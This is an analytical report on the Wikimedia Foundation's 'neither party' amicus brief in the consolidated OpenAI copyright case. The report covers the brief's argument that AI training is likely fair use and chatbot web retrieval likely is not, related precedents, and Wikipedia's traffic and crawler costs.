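# The Wikimedia Foundation's brief in the OpenAI copyright case: AI training and web retrieval as separate uses

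## The lawsuit, the filing and the law it argues about

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia, wants a federal court in New York to hold that copying web pages is not in itself a copyright "use". It argues that training an AI model on the copied pages is likely fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It thinks fair use likely does not apply when a chatbot fetches pages to answer a question and reproduces them in its reply, so the company behind the chatbot would have to follow the licence on each page.

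The Foundation made these arguments in an amicus brief, a written argument to the court from someone who is not a party to the case. This report relies on press accounts of the arguments, chiefly Rijo (2026), *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, and on the Foundation's summary in a public statement of October 30, 2026, parts of which appear in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*.

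### Who is suing whom

The case began as separate suits by authors and news publishers. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and more than a dozen authors sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on September 19, 2023. The named plaintiffs in that class action now include Jonathan Franzen, John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin (Authors Guild, 2026). The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Daily News group, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis also brought their own suits. The five news plaintiffs publish 19 outlets between them.

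By early 2025 twelve such suits were under way in two federal courts, one in northern California and one in Manhattan. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who can send related suits to a single court, to gather them in California. Microsoft would have accepted either place and asked for an experienced judge, according to the panel's *Transfer Order*. The panel chose New York on April 3, 2025. Eight of the twelve suits were already there, and the panel wanted to avoid duplicate discovery (the exchange of documents and testimony before trial) and inconsistent rulings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft get US copyright cases consolidated in New York* (2025). The suits were consolidated before Judge Sidney Stein as In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation, No. 25-md-3143. The consolidation covers the stages before trial, and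 the suits remain separate.

In *Case Management Order No. 1*, his first order in the consolidated case, Stein (2025) adopted the panel's description of what the twelve suits have in common: the allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft trained their large language models, the kind of program that produces ChatGPT's text, on copyrighted works without asking or paying the owners. Web retrieval is not part of that description. It is in the case because the news plaintiffs also complain of copying that happens when ChatGPT or a Microsoft product looks up an article to answer a question.

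The two sides finished discovery in the summer of 2026, and on September 4 both asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can give only when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. The book authors asked him to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed their copyrights by downloading pirated books, training on them and trading them with each other. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, the news plaintiffs accuse the two companies of acquiring their articles, training on them, trading them and "grounding" on them, or having a model write its answers from retrieved text. They also say that OpenAI deliberately removed copyright notices.

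OpenAI filed one motion against the authors, OpenAI (2026), and another against the news plaintiffs. The second, OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion* (2026), opens by dividing the dispute between the language model and Browse, OpenAI's name for ChatGPT's web-browsing function. OpenAI asks Stein to find that both are fair use. As a fallback for Browse, it argues that publishers gave an implied licence if they knew how to block its software and did not do so. Microsoft filed its own motion.

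In these motions, the news plaintiffs are for now pressing their claims about outputs and grounding only against Microsoft, because they have a separate motion pending for sanctions against OpenAI. Stein still has OpenAI's retrieval before him because OpenAI has asked for a ruling in its favour on Browse, which the news plaintiffs oppose. Denying that request would leave the question open for trial without deciding it in the news plaintiffs' favour.

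Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* that the parties' last briefs were due on November 6, with oral argument to follow.

### The filing

The Foundation is not a party to the case. On October 29, 2026, its outside counsel, Rhett O. Millsaps II of the New York firm Lex Lumina, sent Stein a three-page letter (docket number 2361) asking for leave to file an amicus brief, with the proposed brief attached. In August, Stein had ordered anyone wanting to file an amicus brief to ask his permission by motion and to keep to 6,000 words. Because of that order, Rijo reports, the Foundation did not seek the parties' consent first. Its brief is 5,831 words long. Three of the Foundation's own lawyers signed it alongside Millsaps: general counsel Stephen LaPorte, associate general counsel Jacob Rogers and legal counsel Aly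 Marino. The Foundation also made the usual declarations that no party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and that nobody else paid for it. Stein accepted it on November 6 along with the other amicus briefs.

The brief is labeled "in support of neither party" on its title page, which is a fair description of its conclusions. The Foundation agrees with OpenAI and Microsoft on training and with the publishers on retrieval. Its position on the copying of pages in itself also goes against the publishers, who want to hold OpenAI liable from the moment it acquired their articles.

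An applicant to be an amicus has to explain why the court should hear it, and the Foundation gave three reasons. First, it can tell the judge how a ruling on fair use would affect the open-knowledge movement, meaning projects that, like Wikipedia, publish under Creative Commons licences. Second, it has built machine-learning tools for years, and says this experience gives it "a different and more balanced approach to fair use" than either side's. Third, it says neither side has explored deeply how retrieval disturbs the flow of information between human authors and their audiences. In support of the third reason, it cites U.S. v. Yaroshenko (2015), where the court valued an amicus for a fresh perspective on a legal question that the parties had not fully addressed.

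The first reason is the strongest, because the Foundation has a different stake from the parties. They are a technology company, its partner, and authors and publishers who make their living by selling their work, while the Foundation's writers give theirs away on certain conditions. The second reason is essentially the Foundation's description of itself.

The third is open to question, as Rijo remarks. OpenAI spent about nine pages of its 26-page memorandum in the news cases on Browse and about five on training, though for training it could also rely on its longer motion against the authors. The news plaintiffs answered in October with a 76-page brief. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that they argue that retrieval is not fair use and that they never gave an implied licence. The parties have even disputed the effect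 on audiences, at least as measured by web traffic. The news plaintiffs say ChatGPT has reduced visits to their sites, while OpenAI's expert economist, Avi Goldfarb, found no effect. The Foundation's claim therefore holds only if read narrowly. A publisher loses traffic and revenue when readers stop coming, but a volunteer encyclopedia also loses potential editors, and no party to this case has reason to press that point.

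An amicus brief is argument, not evidence. The distinction matters especially at this stage because summary judgment depends on whether the evidence leaves any important fact in dispute, and the parties finished gathering evidence in the summer. The Foundation can argue to Stein how the law should apply to the facts he has, but it cannot add to them. Its statements about harm to Wikipedia do not have the standing of testimony that the other side's lawyers had a chance to test.

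### Training, retrieval and the licence

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of text so that it learns to predict text. OpenAI calls the main stage pretraining. For this stage, the company used a filtered version of a public collection of billions of web pages assembled by the non-profit Common Crawl, and it built further datasets from other websites. After training, the model can answer questions without opening those pages again, though in rare cases it reproduces passages from them. Its information also stops at a certain date, so when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it could not tell users about later events.

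Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching web pages when a user asks a question and giving their text to the model to write from. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in early 2023 so that the model could use information from after its training cut-off date, and has marketed it under several names, including "Browse with Bing" and "ChatGPT Search". One of OpenAI's examples is a user who asks when the Museum of Modern Art opens today, which the model can't reliably answer from training alone but can answer from a web page.

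CC BY-SA, the Creative Commons licence on Wikipedia's text, lets anyone copy and adapt an article, including for commercial use, as *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* points out. In return, they must give credit and put any adapted version under the same licence. These conditions apply only when the copier needs permission, and the law already permits fair use. The Foundation therefore has to address fair use before it can address credit. In its view, a company likely doesn't have to follow the licence when it trains a model on Wikipedia, but likely does when its chatbot reproduces a Wikipedia article in an answer.

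### The four factors

Fair use is a defence in which a company argues that even if it copied, the copying was lawful. US law gives judges four factors to weigh together, and a defendant need not win on all of them.

The first factor is the purpose of the copying. Judges ask whether it was commercial and, above all, whether it was transformative, meaning that it had a new purpose or character and did not merely replace the original. OpenAI argues that journalists wrote their articles to engage readers, whereas it used them in training to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, replies in its own amicus brief that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that even if it did, a court would still have to consider the other three factors.

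The next factor is the nature of the work. Copying a factual, published work is easier to excuse than copying a novel or a private letter. OpenAI uses this argument effectively against the news plaintiffs, whose works in the case include the sports results for July 13, 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. The same argument will help OpenAI less against the novelist George R.R. Martin.

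The third factor is the amount taken. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein, has treated the copying of whole works more leniently than one might expect. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), it allowed Google to scan entire books for a search service. The judges cared less about how much Google had copied than about how much of each book the public could see and use as a substitute for it.

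The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original, which the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs call the "single most important element" of the analysis. The Google decision provides the standard here too. The Second Circuit required a meaningful or significant effect on the market, and it refused to count sales lost because a reader learned a fact from the search results and no longer needed the book. Copyright protects an author's expression of facts but not the facts themselves, so much of the argument about retrieval is over whether a chatbot's answers compete with an article's wording or only pass on the facts it reports. OpenAI says they only pass on facts. The Foundation's description of retrieval, which emphasizes pages that a chatbot reproduces, assumes that at least some answers compete with the wording.

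### Judging each use separately

The Foundation's middle position requires the court to judge training and retrieval separately, rather than give OpenAI one answer for everything it does. Suppose that OpenAI copied Wikipedia's article on a hurricane into a training set in 2022, and that ChatGPT fetched the same article last week for a user asking about storm damage. The court would have to apply the four fair use factors to each use and be willing to reach opposite results about the same article.

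Both sides in the case already treat training and web retrieval as separate uses, as the Foundation does. OpenAI applies the four fair use factors once to training and again to Browse, and describes the copying in each as separate. In a footnote it adds that anyone who thinks a particular ChatGPT answer is too close to an article would have to make a separate case for infringement. The news plaintiffs likewise list acquiring, training, grounding and trading as separate wrongs by OpenAI and Microsoft. The US government also distinguishes between uses. In early September the Justice Department backed OpenAI on training, as Richer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case*. According to Lowenstein's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, a law firm's client note, the department argued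 that courts must assess fair use "use by use" and should keep internal training apart from public outputs.

The government separates training from retrieval to protect training. In its view, if ChatGPT sometimes gives users too much of someone's article, the problem is with the answer and should not make the training unlawful after the fact. The Foundation accepts this, but reasons that the same separation prevents OpenAI from using the arguments for training to defend retrieval. OpenAI would therefore have to show separately that fetching and reproducing pages is transformative and does little enough harm to the market.

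The publishers and the Foundation disagree about where to draw the lines between uses. The publishers, unlike the Foundation, also count acquiring a page as a use.

The two sides also dispute how much the older cases are worth after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, which concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol based on a photographer's picture. OpenAI cites the decision to argue that its copying was justified because it served the public without giving the public access to the copies. The Copyright Alliance says Warhol significantly undermines the fair use decisions on which OpenAI and Microsoft rely. The Google decision came eight years before Warhol. If the Alliance is right, OpenAI's position may be weaker than its memorandum suggests, and so may the Wikimedia Foundation's defense of training.

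### "Likely" and "likely not"

Fair use depends heavily on the facts of each case, so the word "likely" matters in the Foundation's argument. Rijo reports the Foundation as arguing that training was "likely" fair use and that retrieval was "likely not". According to the headline of the same article, the Foundation asked the judge to rule that ChatGPT's retrieval "is not fair use". Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) also omits the qualifier, and reports the Foundation as saying that chatbots should need rights holders' authorisation to reproduce their material. The A.V. Club went further and reported that, in essence, the Foundation wants copyrighted material kept out of retrieval.

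These versions simplify and overstate the position. "Likely not" means that some retrieval products could still be fair use, such as one that gives users only a bare fact and a link, which is how OpenAI describes Browse. On training, "likely" is weaker than the ruling OpenAI wants from Stein, that training is fair use as a matter of law. A company that lost on fair use could still include Wikipedia in a chatbot's answers, but it would need permission, which Wikipedia's license already grants to anyone who gives credit and shares adapted versions on the same terms.

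## Why the Foundation fears a complete win for either side

The Foundation takes neither side because it expects a complete win for either to harm it. In its October 30 statement, which The A.V. Club quotes, it warned that a "too restrictive version of fair use could inhibit technological innovation" and leave open-source projects like Wikipedia with fewer useful tools. It also warned that "blanket fair use" could lead to "a more closed web" and "a lack of available secondary source materials". Stephen LaPorte, its general counsel, said a careless ruling could "threaten the sustainability of free knowledge, and stifle the development of open source technologies".

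Both warnings are predictions, and each depends on several steps, any of which could fail.

### Fewer tools for volunteers

If Judge Stein ruled that training needs permission, AI developers would have to buy licences for text or do without it. Some would build weaker models or none, and Wikipedia's volunteers would miss out on some useful tools.

Such a ruling would burden small developers more than large ones. The billions of web pages in a training set have a vast number of owners. OpenAI and Microsoft can afford to license large collections, but a university group or a volunteer project mostly can't. The open-source developers LaPorte mentions are therefore most at risk, and a narrow rule might even protect the largest companies from competition. It would also mostly affect future tools, since people already have copies of the models that developers have released for download.

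The Foundation says language models can help volunteers spot vandalism, detect copyright violations and find articles that need work, according to Folha de S.Paulo. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), a guide in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, describes a planned automated system, possibly using AI, that should let volunteers act on persistent abusers' edits 20% faster. Another project should help administrators respond to bursts of vandalism 10% faster. All of these tools check or sort text rather than write the encyclopedia, and earlier this year Wikipedia banned AI-generated content from its pages.

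Neither Folha nor The A.V. Club names a particular tool or reports what its developers trained it on, and the training data probably differs from job to job. A vandalism detector can learn from Wikipedia's own edit history, where volunteers have in effect labelled bad edits by undoing them. That text is under copyright, but its licence already allows reuse on conditions, so developers could still use it under a narrow reading of fair use. A plagiarism checker has to compare a new passage with books and articles that other people own. This involves copying, but it doesn't require a model that writes text, and it looks much like the book search the Second Circuit allowed Google to run.

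The warning is most convincing for tools built on general-purpose language models, because those models are trained on text from across the web. Software that helps volunteers by reading an article and pointing out its gaps, for example, needs a model trained on other people's writing. A complete win for the publishers would therefore probably slow the improvement of Wikipedia's tools, but it is much less likely to take away the ones that do routine work.

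### A more closed web

The other warning concerns Wikipedia's sources. Because Wikipedia bans original research, volunteers have to base articles on published sources, mainly secondary ones such as newspapers, journals and books that report on or analyse a subject. If chatbots could lawfully reproduce those sources without paying, publishers would lose readers and licensing income. Publishers that couldn't use copyright to stop this would have only technical barriers left, so they might put their pages behind paywalls. They might also go out of business. Either way, volunteers would have less to cite.

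There is some evidence that publishers are losing readers, though most of it concerns Google. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers by the trade group Digital Content Next, in which visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. The survey can't separate AI from other causes. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a 2026 field experiment by Agarwal and Sen that is better suited to isolating AI's effect. It followed 1,000 users for two weeks and found that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, substantially reduced clicks to websites. However, Google is not a defendant in this case, and OpenAI's own expert found that ChatGPT had no effect on visits to the news plaintiffs' sites.

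It is less clear that publishers would respond by closing their sites in a way that hurts Wikipedia. Sites that block AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, often do so through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler still shows the page to a volunteer with a web browser, so even a steep rise in the number of sites blocking crawlers would not by itself leave Wikipedia short of sources.

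Paywalls would hurt more, but Wikipedia could partly work around them. It allows citations to paywalled sources, and a programme called The Wikipedia Library gives experienced editors free access to many subscription collections. Newcomers who want to improve an article and readers who want to check a footnote would lose most. The most serious version of the Foundation's warning, and the hardest to test in advance, is that publishers may cut their reporting because it no longer pays. Library subscriptions would not replace that reporting.

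OpenAI's implied-licence argument could speed up the closing of the web. If Stein accepts that not blocking Browse amounts to permission, any publisher that objects to chatbots using its articles will have a strong legal reason to block them.

Crawlers also strain open sites before any chatbot reproduces their text. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), a blog post that argues the copyright owners' side, cites an April 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members host free-to-read research papers. More than 90% of the 66 members surveyed had seen AI bots scraping their sites, and about two-thirds of those had experienced service disruptions. These repositories are among the best sources for Wikipedia's volunteers. Yet the Foundation's proposed rule would do little to protect them, because under it copying pages doesn't count as a copyright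 "use" at all.

### Readers lost to AI answers

Wikipedia is a publisher too, and researchers can study its losses more closely than those of most publishers because the Foundation releases detailed traffic data. In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, a fall it attributed to generative AI and AI search summaries, as Pew Research Center notes. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Foundation said that "with fewer visits to Wikipedia, fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" and that donations could fall as well.

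By spring 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation no longer expected those readers to come back on their own. Its draft annual plan for 2026–27 says that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived through Google search and that this flow is in "structural decline". According to Datta, one of the plan's targets is to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

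Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, both at the University of Washington, isolated one of the possible causes of the 8% fall, Google's AI Overviews. Google made these part of its standard search in the United States in May 2024, but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers therefore compared visits from search engines to the same articles in different languages from December 2023 to December 2024, using about 500,000 articles in English and German and 531,000 in English and French.

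In the German comparison, the average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before the change and 3,559 after it, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. English articles kept 84.3% of their earlier traffic and German ones 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives about 94.5%, so English Wikipedia received roughly 5.5% fewer search visits than it would have if it had followed the German trend. The French comparison gives a loss of 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

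This figure probably understates the effect when an Overview appears, since most of English Wikipedia's readers live outside the United States and Google showed Overviews for only some searches. But AI Overviews are unlikely to explain the whole decline, because German Wikipedia fell about two-thirds as steeply as English, even though Overviews were not yet standard in German. Some of that shared decline may be seasonal, because the "before" months ran from December to April, and some may be due to chatbots.

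The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, published in May, cites an estimate of about 15% for English Wikipedia, apparently from an earlier version of the same research. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google objects to using search referrals as the measure. Some Wikipedians doubt that AI is the main problem. An analysis in The Signpost (2026) cites figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb showing that Wikipedia's monthly visits fell by 23%, or more than 1.1 billion, between 2022 and 2025. Its author calls AI summaries "the convenient explanation" and suspects a generational change. The author also thinks the human audience is smaller than the charts show, because the Foundation's filters miss some bots.

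The effect of losing visits depends on which readers stop coming. According to the draft plan's estimates, Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and about 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Someone who only wanted to know an actor's age was unlikely to become an editor, so a 5% fall in search visits need not mean 5% fewer editors. There is little evidence on this. Lyu and colleagues (2025), whose study Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise, looked at recently created, popular articles after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The articles most similar to ChatGPT's output lost more views than the others, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker.

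That study raises a problem for the Foundation's position. ChatGPT had no retrieval in its first months, so any readers who left Wikipedia for it then were relying on what the model had learned in training. 404 Media reports that the Foundation attributes the decline both to chatbots trained on its articles and to search engines that summarise them. In court, however, it objects only to retrieval. A ruling on its terms might add credit and links to answers that a chatbot writes from a fetched page, but it would not affect readers who get good enough answers from the trained model alone.

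### What the crawlers cost

AI companies also cost the Foundation money when they collect its pages. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 slide deck from the Foundation, reports that bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. The gap comes from how the Foundation stores pages. It keeps temporary copies of popular articles in caches, which can serve them cheaply. Human readers tend to want the same articles at the same time, so the caches can handle most of their requests. Bots visit everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and those requests go through to the main data centre.

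Bots and other automated visitors made more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia in 2025, according to Pew. In July 2026 the New York Times, itself a plaintiff in this case, reported that bots associated with AI training made up nearly a third of the Foundation's most bandwidth-heavy traffic. Copyhype repeats that figure and quotes the Foundation's chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, as complaining that "there is a literal dollar cost to that behavior." The 65% figure from 2025 covered bots of every kind, so the newer figure doesn't mean that the load has halved. Scrapers also take up staff time, and Datta lists a target of halving the hours that the Foundation's reliability engineers spend fighting them.

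Copyhype argues that courts should count these costs against AI companies when deciding whether training is fair use. If fair use lets the companies copy freely, it argues, they keep the profits while institutions like the Foundation pay for the servers. Wikipedia is its main example. Three months later, the Foundation still told Stein that training is likely fair use.

The Foundation agrees that scrapers do damage, but it treats this as an infrastructure problem that it can handle by limiting traffic and charging heavy users. That makes sense for server costs, because a crawler that downloads a million pages too fast puts the same load on the servers whether or not the pages are in copyright. The drawback is that the Foundation has to solve the problem itself, and a small research repository facing the same crawlers may not have the engineers to do that.

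### Wikimedia Enterprise and the Foundation's own interest

In 2025 the Foundation asked AI companies to stop scraping Wikipedia and use its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, instead. Enterprise supplies Wikipedia's articles in a form that software can process easily, with a free plan and paid ones for heavier use. In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, but not OpenAI. The partners give financial support in return for data that is easier to use in training, as *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* explains.

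These companies are paying for delivery of the articles, which anyone can already reuse under their licence. The Foundation couldn't sell an exemption from the licence's terms, because the volunteers own the copyright in what they write.

The Foundation's draft plan is to expand several sources of revenue, including Enterprise, and to move more commercial bots from the public servers to the paid service. Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the Foundation presented a wider strategy in July at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots. This raises the question of whether the rule the Foundation proposes to Stein would also increase Enterprise sales.

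The Foundation's position on scraping and training mostly does not serve its commercial interests. It is telling the court that AI companies may copy its pages and train on them without permission, which weakens any legal pressure on them to become customers. Requiring permission for training could also benefit the Foundation, because its huge, openly licensed encyclopedia would become more valuable to AI companies that could meet the licence's conditions. They would have to negotiate for most other text of similar quality.

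The Foundation does have a stake in retrieval. A chatbot that answers questions about current events needs fresh copies of articles, and a company that has to credit them needs reliable information about where they came from. A paid feed could supply both. Credit and links would probably matter more to the Foundation than Enterprise does, because donations still pay for most of its work and donors have to find the site first. The plan also includes a framework for crediting Wikipedia, and Datta reports that the Foundation intends to measure how many people arrive from sites that use the framework.

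The Foundation therefore has an interest in the outcome, and its argument on retrieval serves that interest. This gives readers a reason to check its claims about harm against data from other sources. But self-interest does not explain the brief as a whole well, because the brief gives up the Foundation's leverage on training and asks for a retrieval rule that would bind the Foundation's own customers, including Microsoft, a defendant in the case.

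## Copying pages from the web: is scraping itself a "use"?

OpenAI's software has to copy a web page before the company can train a model on it or quote it in an answer. According to Rijo, the Foundation told Stein that merely copying a page is not yet a "use" of it in the sense that matters to copyright law. Under this argument, a court would ignore the copy and judge only what OpenAI later did with it.

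The plaintiffs want OpenAI to be liable as soon as it acquires their work, whatever happens next. Suppose OpenAI downloaded a newspaper article in 2021 and a filter removed it before training began. Under the plaintiffs' theory, OpenAI infringed unless it can justify the download separately from any later use, while under the Foundation's theory, a court would have no need to judge the download under copyright law.

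The difference matters even more for articles that did reach a model. If Stein finds that training is fair use but that acquisition is a separate use, the publishers could lose on training and still win large damages. American law gives an owner one award of statutory damages per work, however many times the defendant infringed it, so winning on either use would be enough. The award falls within a range set by Congress, and the owner doesn't have to prove a loss. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers want damages for each article rather than each newspaper issue. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts trace 6.3 million articles to training. At the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, awards for all of them would total about $4.7 billion.

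### The plaintiffs' case for liability at acquisition

The book authors have the more damaging facts. In their motion, they say that an OpenAI employee downloaded books in October and November 2018 from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site that the US Trade Representative lists as a "notorious market", and that two other employees later downloaded more (Class Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI used the books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It internally called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", but the GPT-3 paper listed them as "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns.

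The Copyright Act gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. The authors argue that downloading a book reproduces it, so OpenAI must justify the downloads. They read the Warhol decision as requiring a separate justification for each use, and they say OpenAI downloaded the books to avoid paying for them. In their view, training a model on the files afterwards can't justify the downloads, even if the training was transformative.

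They find support in American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), in which the Second Circuit refused to excuse an oil company whose researcher photocopied journal articles for his files. The fair use statute names research as one of its purposes, but the judges thought that if research excused this kind of copying, a newspaper could also fill its reporters' shelves with photocopied books on journalism. They also cite Stein himself, who wrote in a 2002 music case that the first fair use factor weighs against someone who profits from a work without paying the usual price.

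The news publishers have a harder time showing that OpenAI avoided paying for their articles, because many were free to read. PPC Land reports that their brief treats acquisition as the first of five stages of copying. The datasets it covers are WebText, which OpenAI created for GPT-2; an expanded version for later models; and the Common Crawl archive. The publishers say they never authorised that archive and point out that Common Crawl's terms require users to respect the terms of the sites it copies.

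OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. Its licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. The publishers complain that OpenAI took their articles on terms they had never agreed to, which is different from piracy of the LibGen kind.

### What the judge decided in Bartz v. Anthropic

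The authors' best precedent is Bartz v. Anthropic, a San Francisco case that three writers brought against the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, and it later bought print books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the files in a central digital library and chose books from it for training.

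In June 2025 Judge William Alsup divided this conduct into separate uses. He found that training was highly transformative and fair. He also found it fair to scan the books Anthropic had bought, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy the company owned. But he held that building and keeping the pirated library was "its own use" and not a transformative one. "Piracy was the point", he wrote, since Anthropic could have paid for such a library and chose not to.

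That left the pirated books for a trial. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which PPC Land describes as the largest publicly reported figure for a copyright claim in the AI industry. Anthropic had already won on training, and its liability came from how it had acquired the books. That is why the authors suing OpenAI put acquisition first in their own motion.

Alsup decided that a company can't build a permanent, general-purpose library out of pirated books and then justify it by training on some of them. The Class Plaintiffs quote a broader passage, in which he says that anyone who copies a book from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop", even if they immediately put the copy to a transformative use and then discard it. That rule would settle the matter against OpenAI. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026), in a brief for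 another AI case, point out that Alsup went on to say he "need not decide this case on that rule". They are right that this makes the passage a remark rather than a ruling.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different view that week in Kadrey v. Meta, which Meta won. He treated Meta's downloading of pirated books as part of the training it served. He wrote that calling the downloads "piracy" and therefore unfair "begs the question", because fair use analysis exists to determine whether the copying was unlawful. The Class Plaintiffs reply that Meta downloaded its books solely for training, whereas OpenAI put its copies to several other uses. The public version of their motion redacts those uses.

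If Stein follows either judge, he will have to ask why OpenAI downloaded the books and what it did with them. He doesn't have to follow either. His ruling will be the first on AI training in the Second Circuit, according to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. Neither judge's decision goes as far as the Foundation would like. Even Chhabria, who refused to treat downloading separately, thought Meta had to justify it under the four factors.

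### Two positions in between

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, filed their brief in August in In re Mosaic LLM Litigation, a California case. They argue that fair use should not depend on where a company got its data. If the purpose is transformative, they say, the copying that serves it is also transformative, whether or not the source was authorised.

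Part of the brief's argument is about good faith. The Supreme Court has cast doubt on whether a copier's good or bad faith matters to fair use, and in Google v. Oracle (2021) it quoted the remark that fair use "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". The brief borrows an example from a standard copyright treatise, in which an undercover reporter lies to get a politician's private papers. It argues that the public should not lose the story because the reporter lied.

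The rest of the argument is practical and closer to the Foundation's concerns. Common Crawl holds more than 9.5 petabytes of web data, and by one estimate that the brief cites, developers used it to build at least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023. No researcher could trace and license every page in it, so a rule that required lawful sourcing throughout would favour the richest companies. This argument is good for web pages in general but weaker for LibGen, because a company that downloads from a pirate library knows the copies are pirated and can usually buy the same books elsewhere.

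Publishers have attacked this part of the argument. Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training* reports that, in the Meta case, an association of scientific publishers said the argument would mean "anything goes" in sourcing so long as the final use was lawful. The Copyright Alliance's brief to Stein is more moderate. It argues that the knowing use of pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use, but not that it defeats the defence automatically.

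Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, offers a better way to tell the cases apart in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which also supports neither party. He argues that getting training material from "unsavory sources" is a matter for the fourth factor, the effect on the market, and "not a distinct use". Whether the company had lawful access to a work may also matter under that factor, in appropriate circumstances.

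Under this approach, the court would consider what the owner lost. A novelist whose book OpenAI took from LibGen can say that she lost at least the price of a copy. A newspaper that showed an article free to every visitor can't claim a lost sale when a crawler visited, although it may claim a lost licence fee. The court could count OpenAI's choice of sources against it when deciding whether training was fair, but if it found training fair, the plaintiffs couldn't win separately over how OpenAI obtained the works.

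The US government's September statement seems to support the same view. As Sag describes it, the Justice Department treats assembling the data and exposing the model to it as a single step in the analysis. Companies can't yet rely on that. *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* (2026), a note from the law firm Revera, warns that acquiring data unlawfully remains a separate risk because of Bartz.

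### Can a copy be "not a use"?

The EFF and Sag both treat scraping as copying that fair use can excuse. According to Rijo, the Foundation would leave scraping out of the analysis. That position is hard for a court to accept because the Copyright Act lists reproduction first among an owner's exclusive rights, and a person can infringe that right without publishing or selling anything.

A court could hold that a scraped page isn't legally a "copy". The Copyright Act covers only copies that last for more than a "transitory duration", and in Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008) the Second Circuit held that data passing through a cable company's buffer in about a second did not qualify. A page that a chatbot holds in memory for a moment might not qualify either, but a training set that a company stores for years does.

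The Foundation could also rely on permission. Anyone who puts up a public page expects browsers to copy it, since nobody could read it otherwise. Wikipedia's licence also expressly allows copying, and requires credit only when the copier shares the text with others. The Foundation therefore needs the scraping argument only for other publishers' work. But even when permission makes a copy lawful, the copy is still a use, and a publisher can limit or refuse permission.

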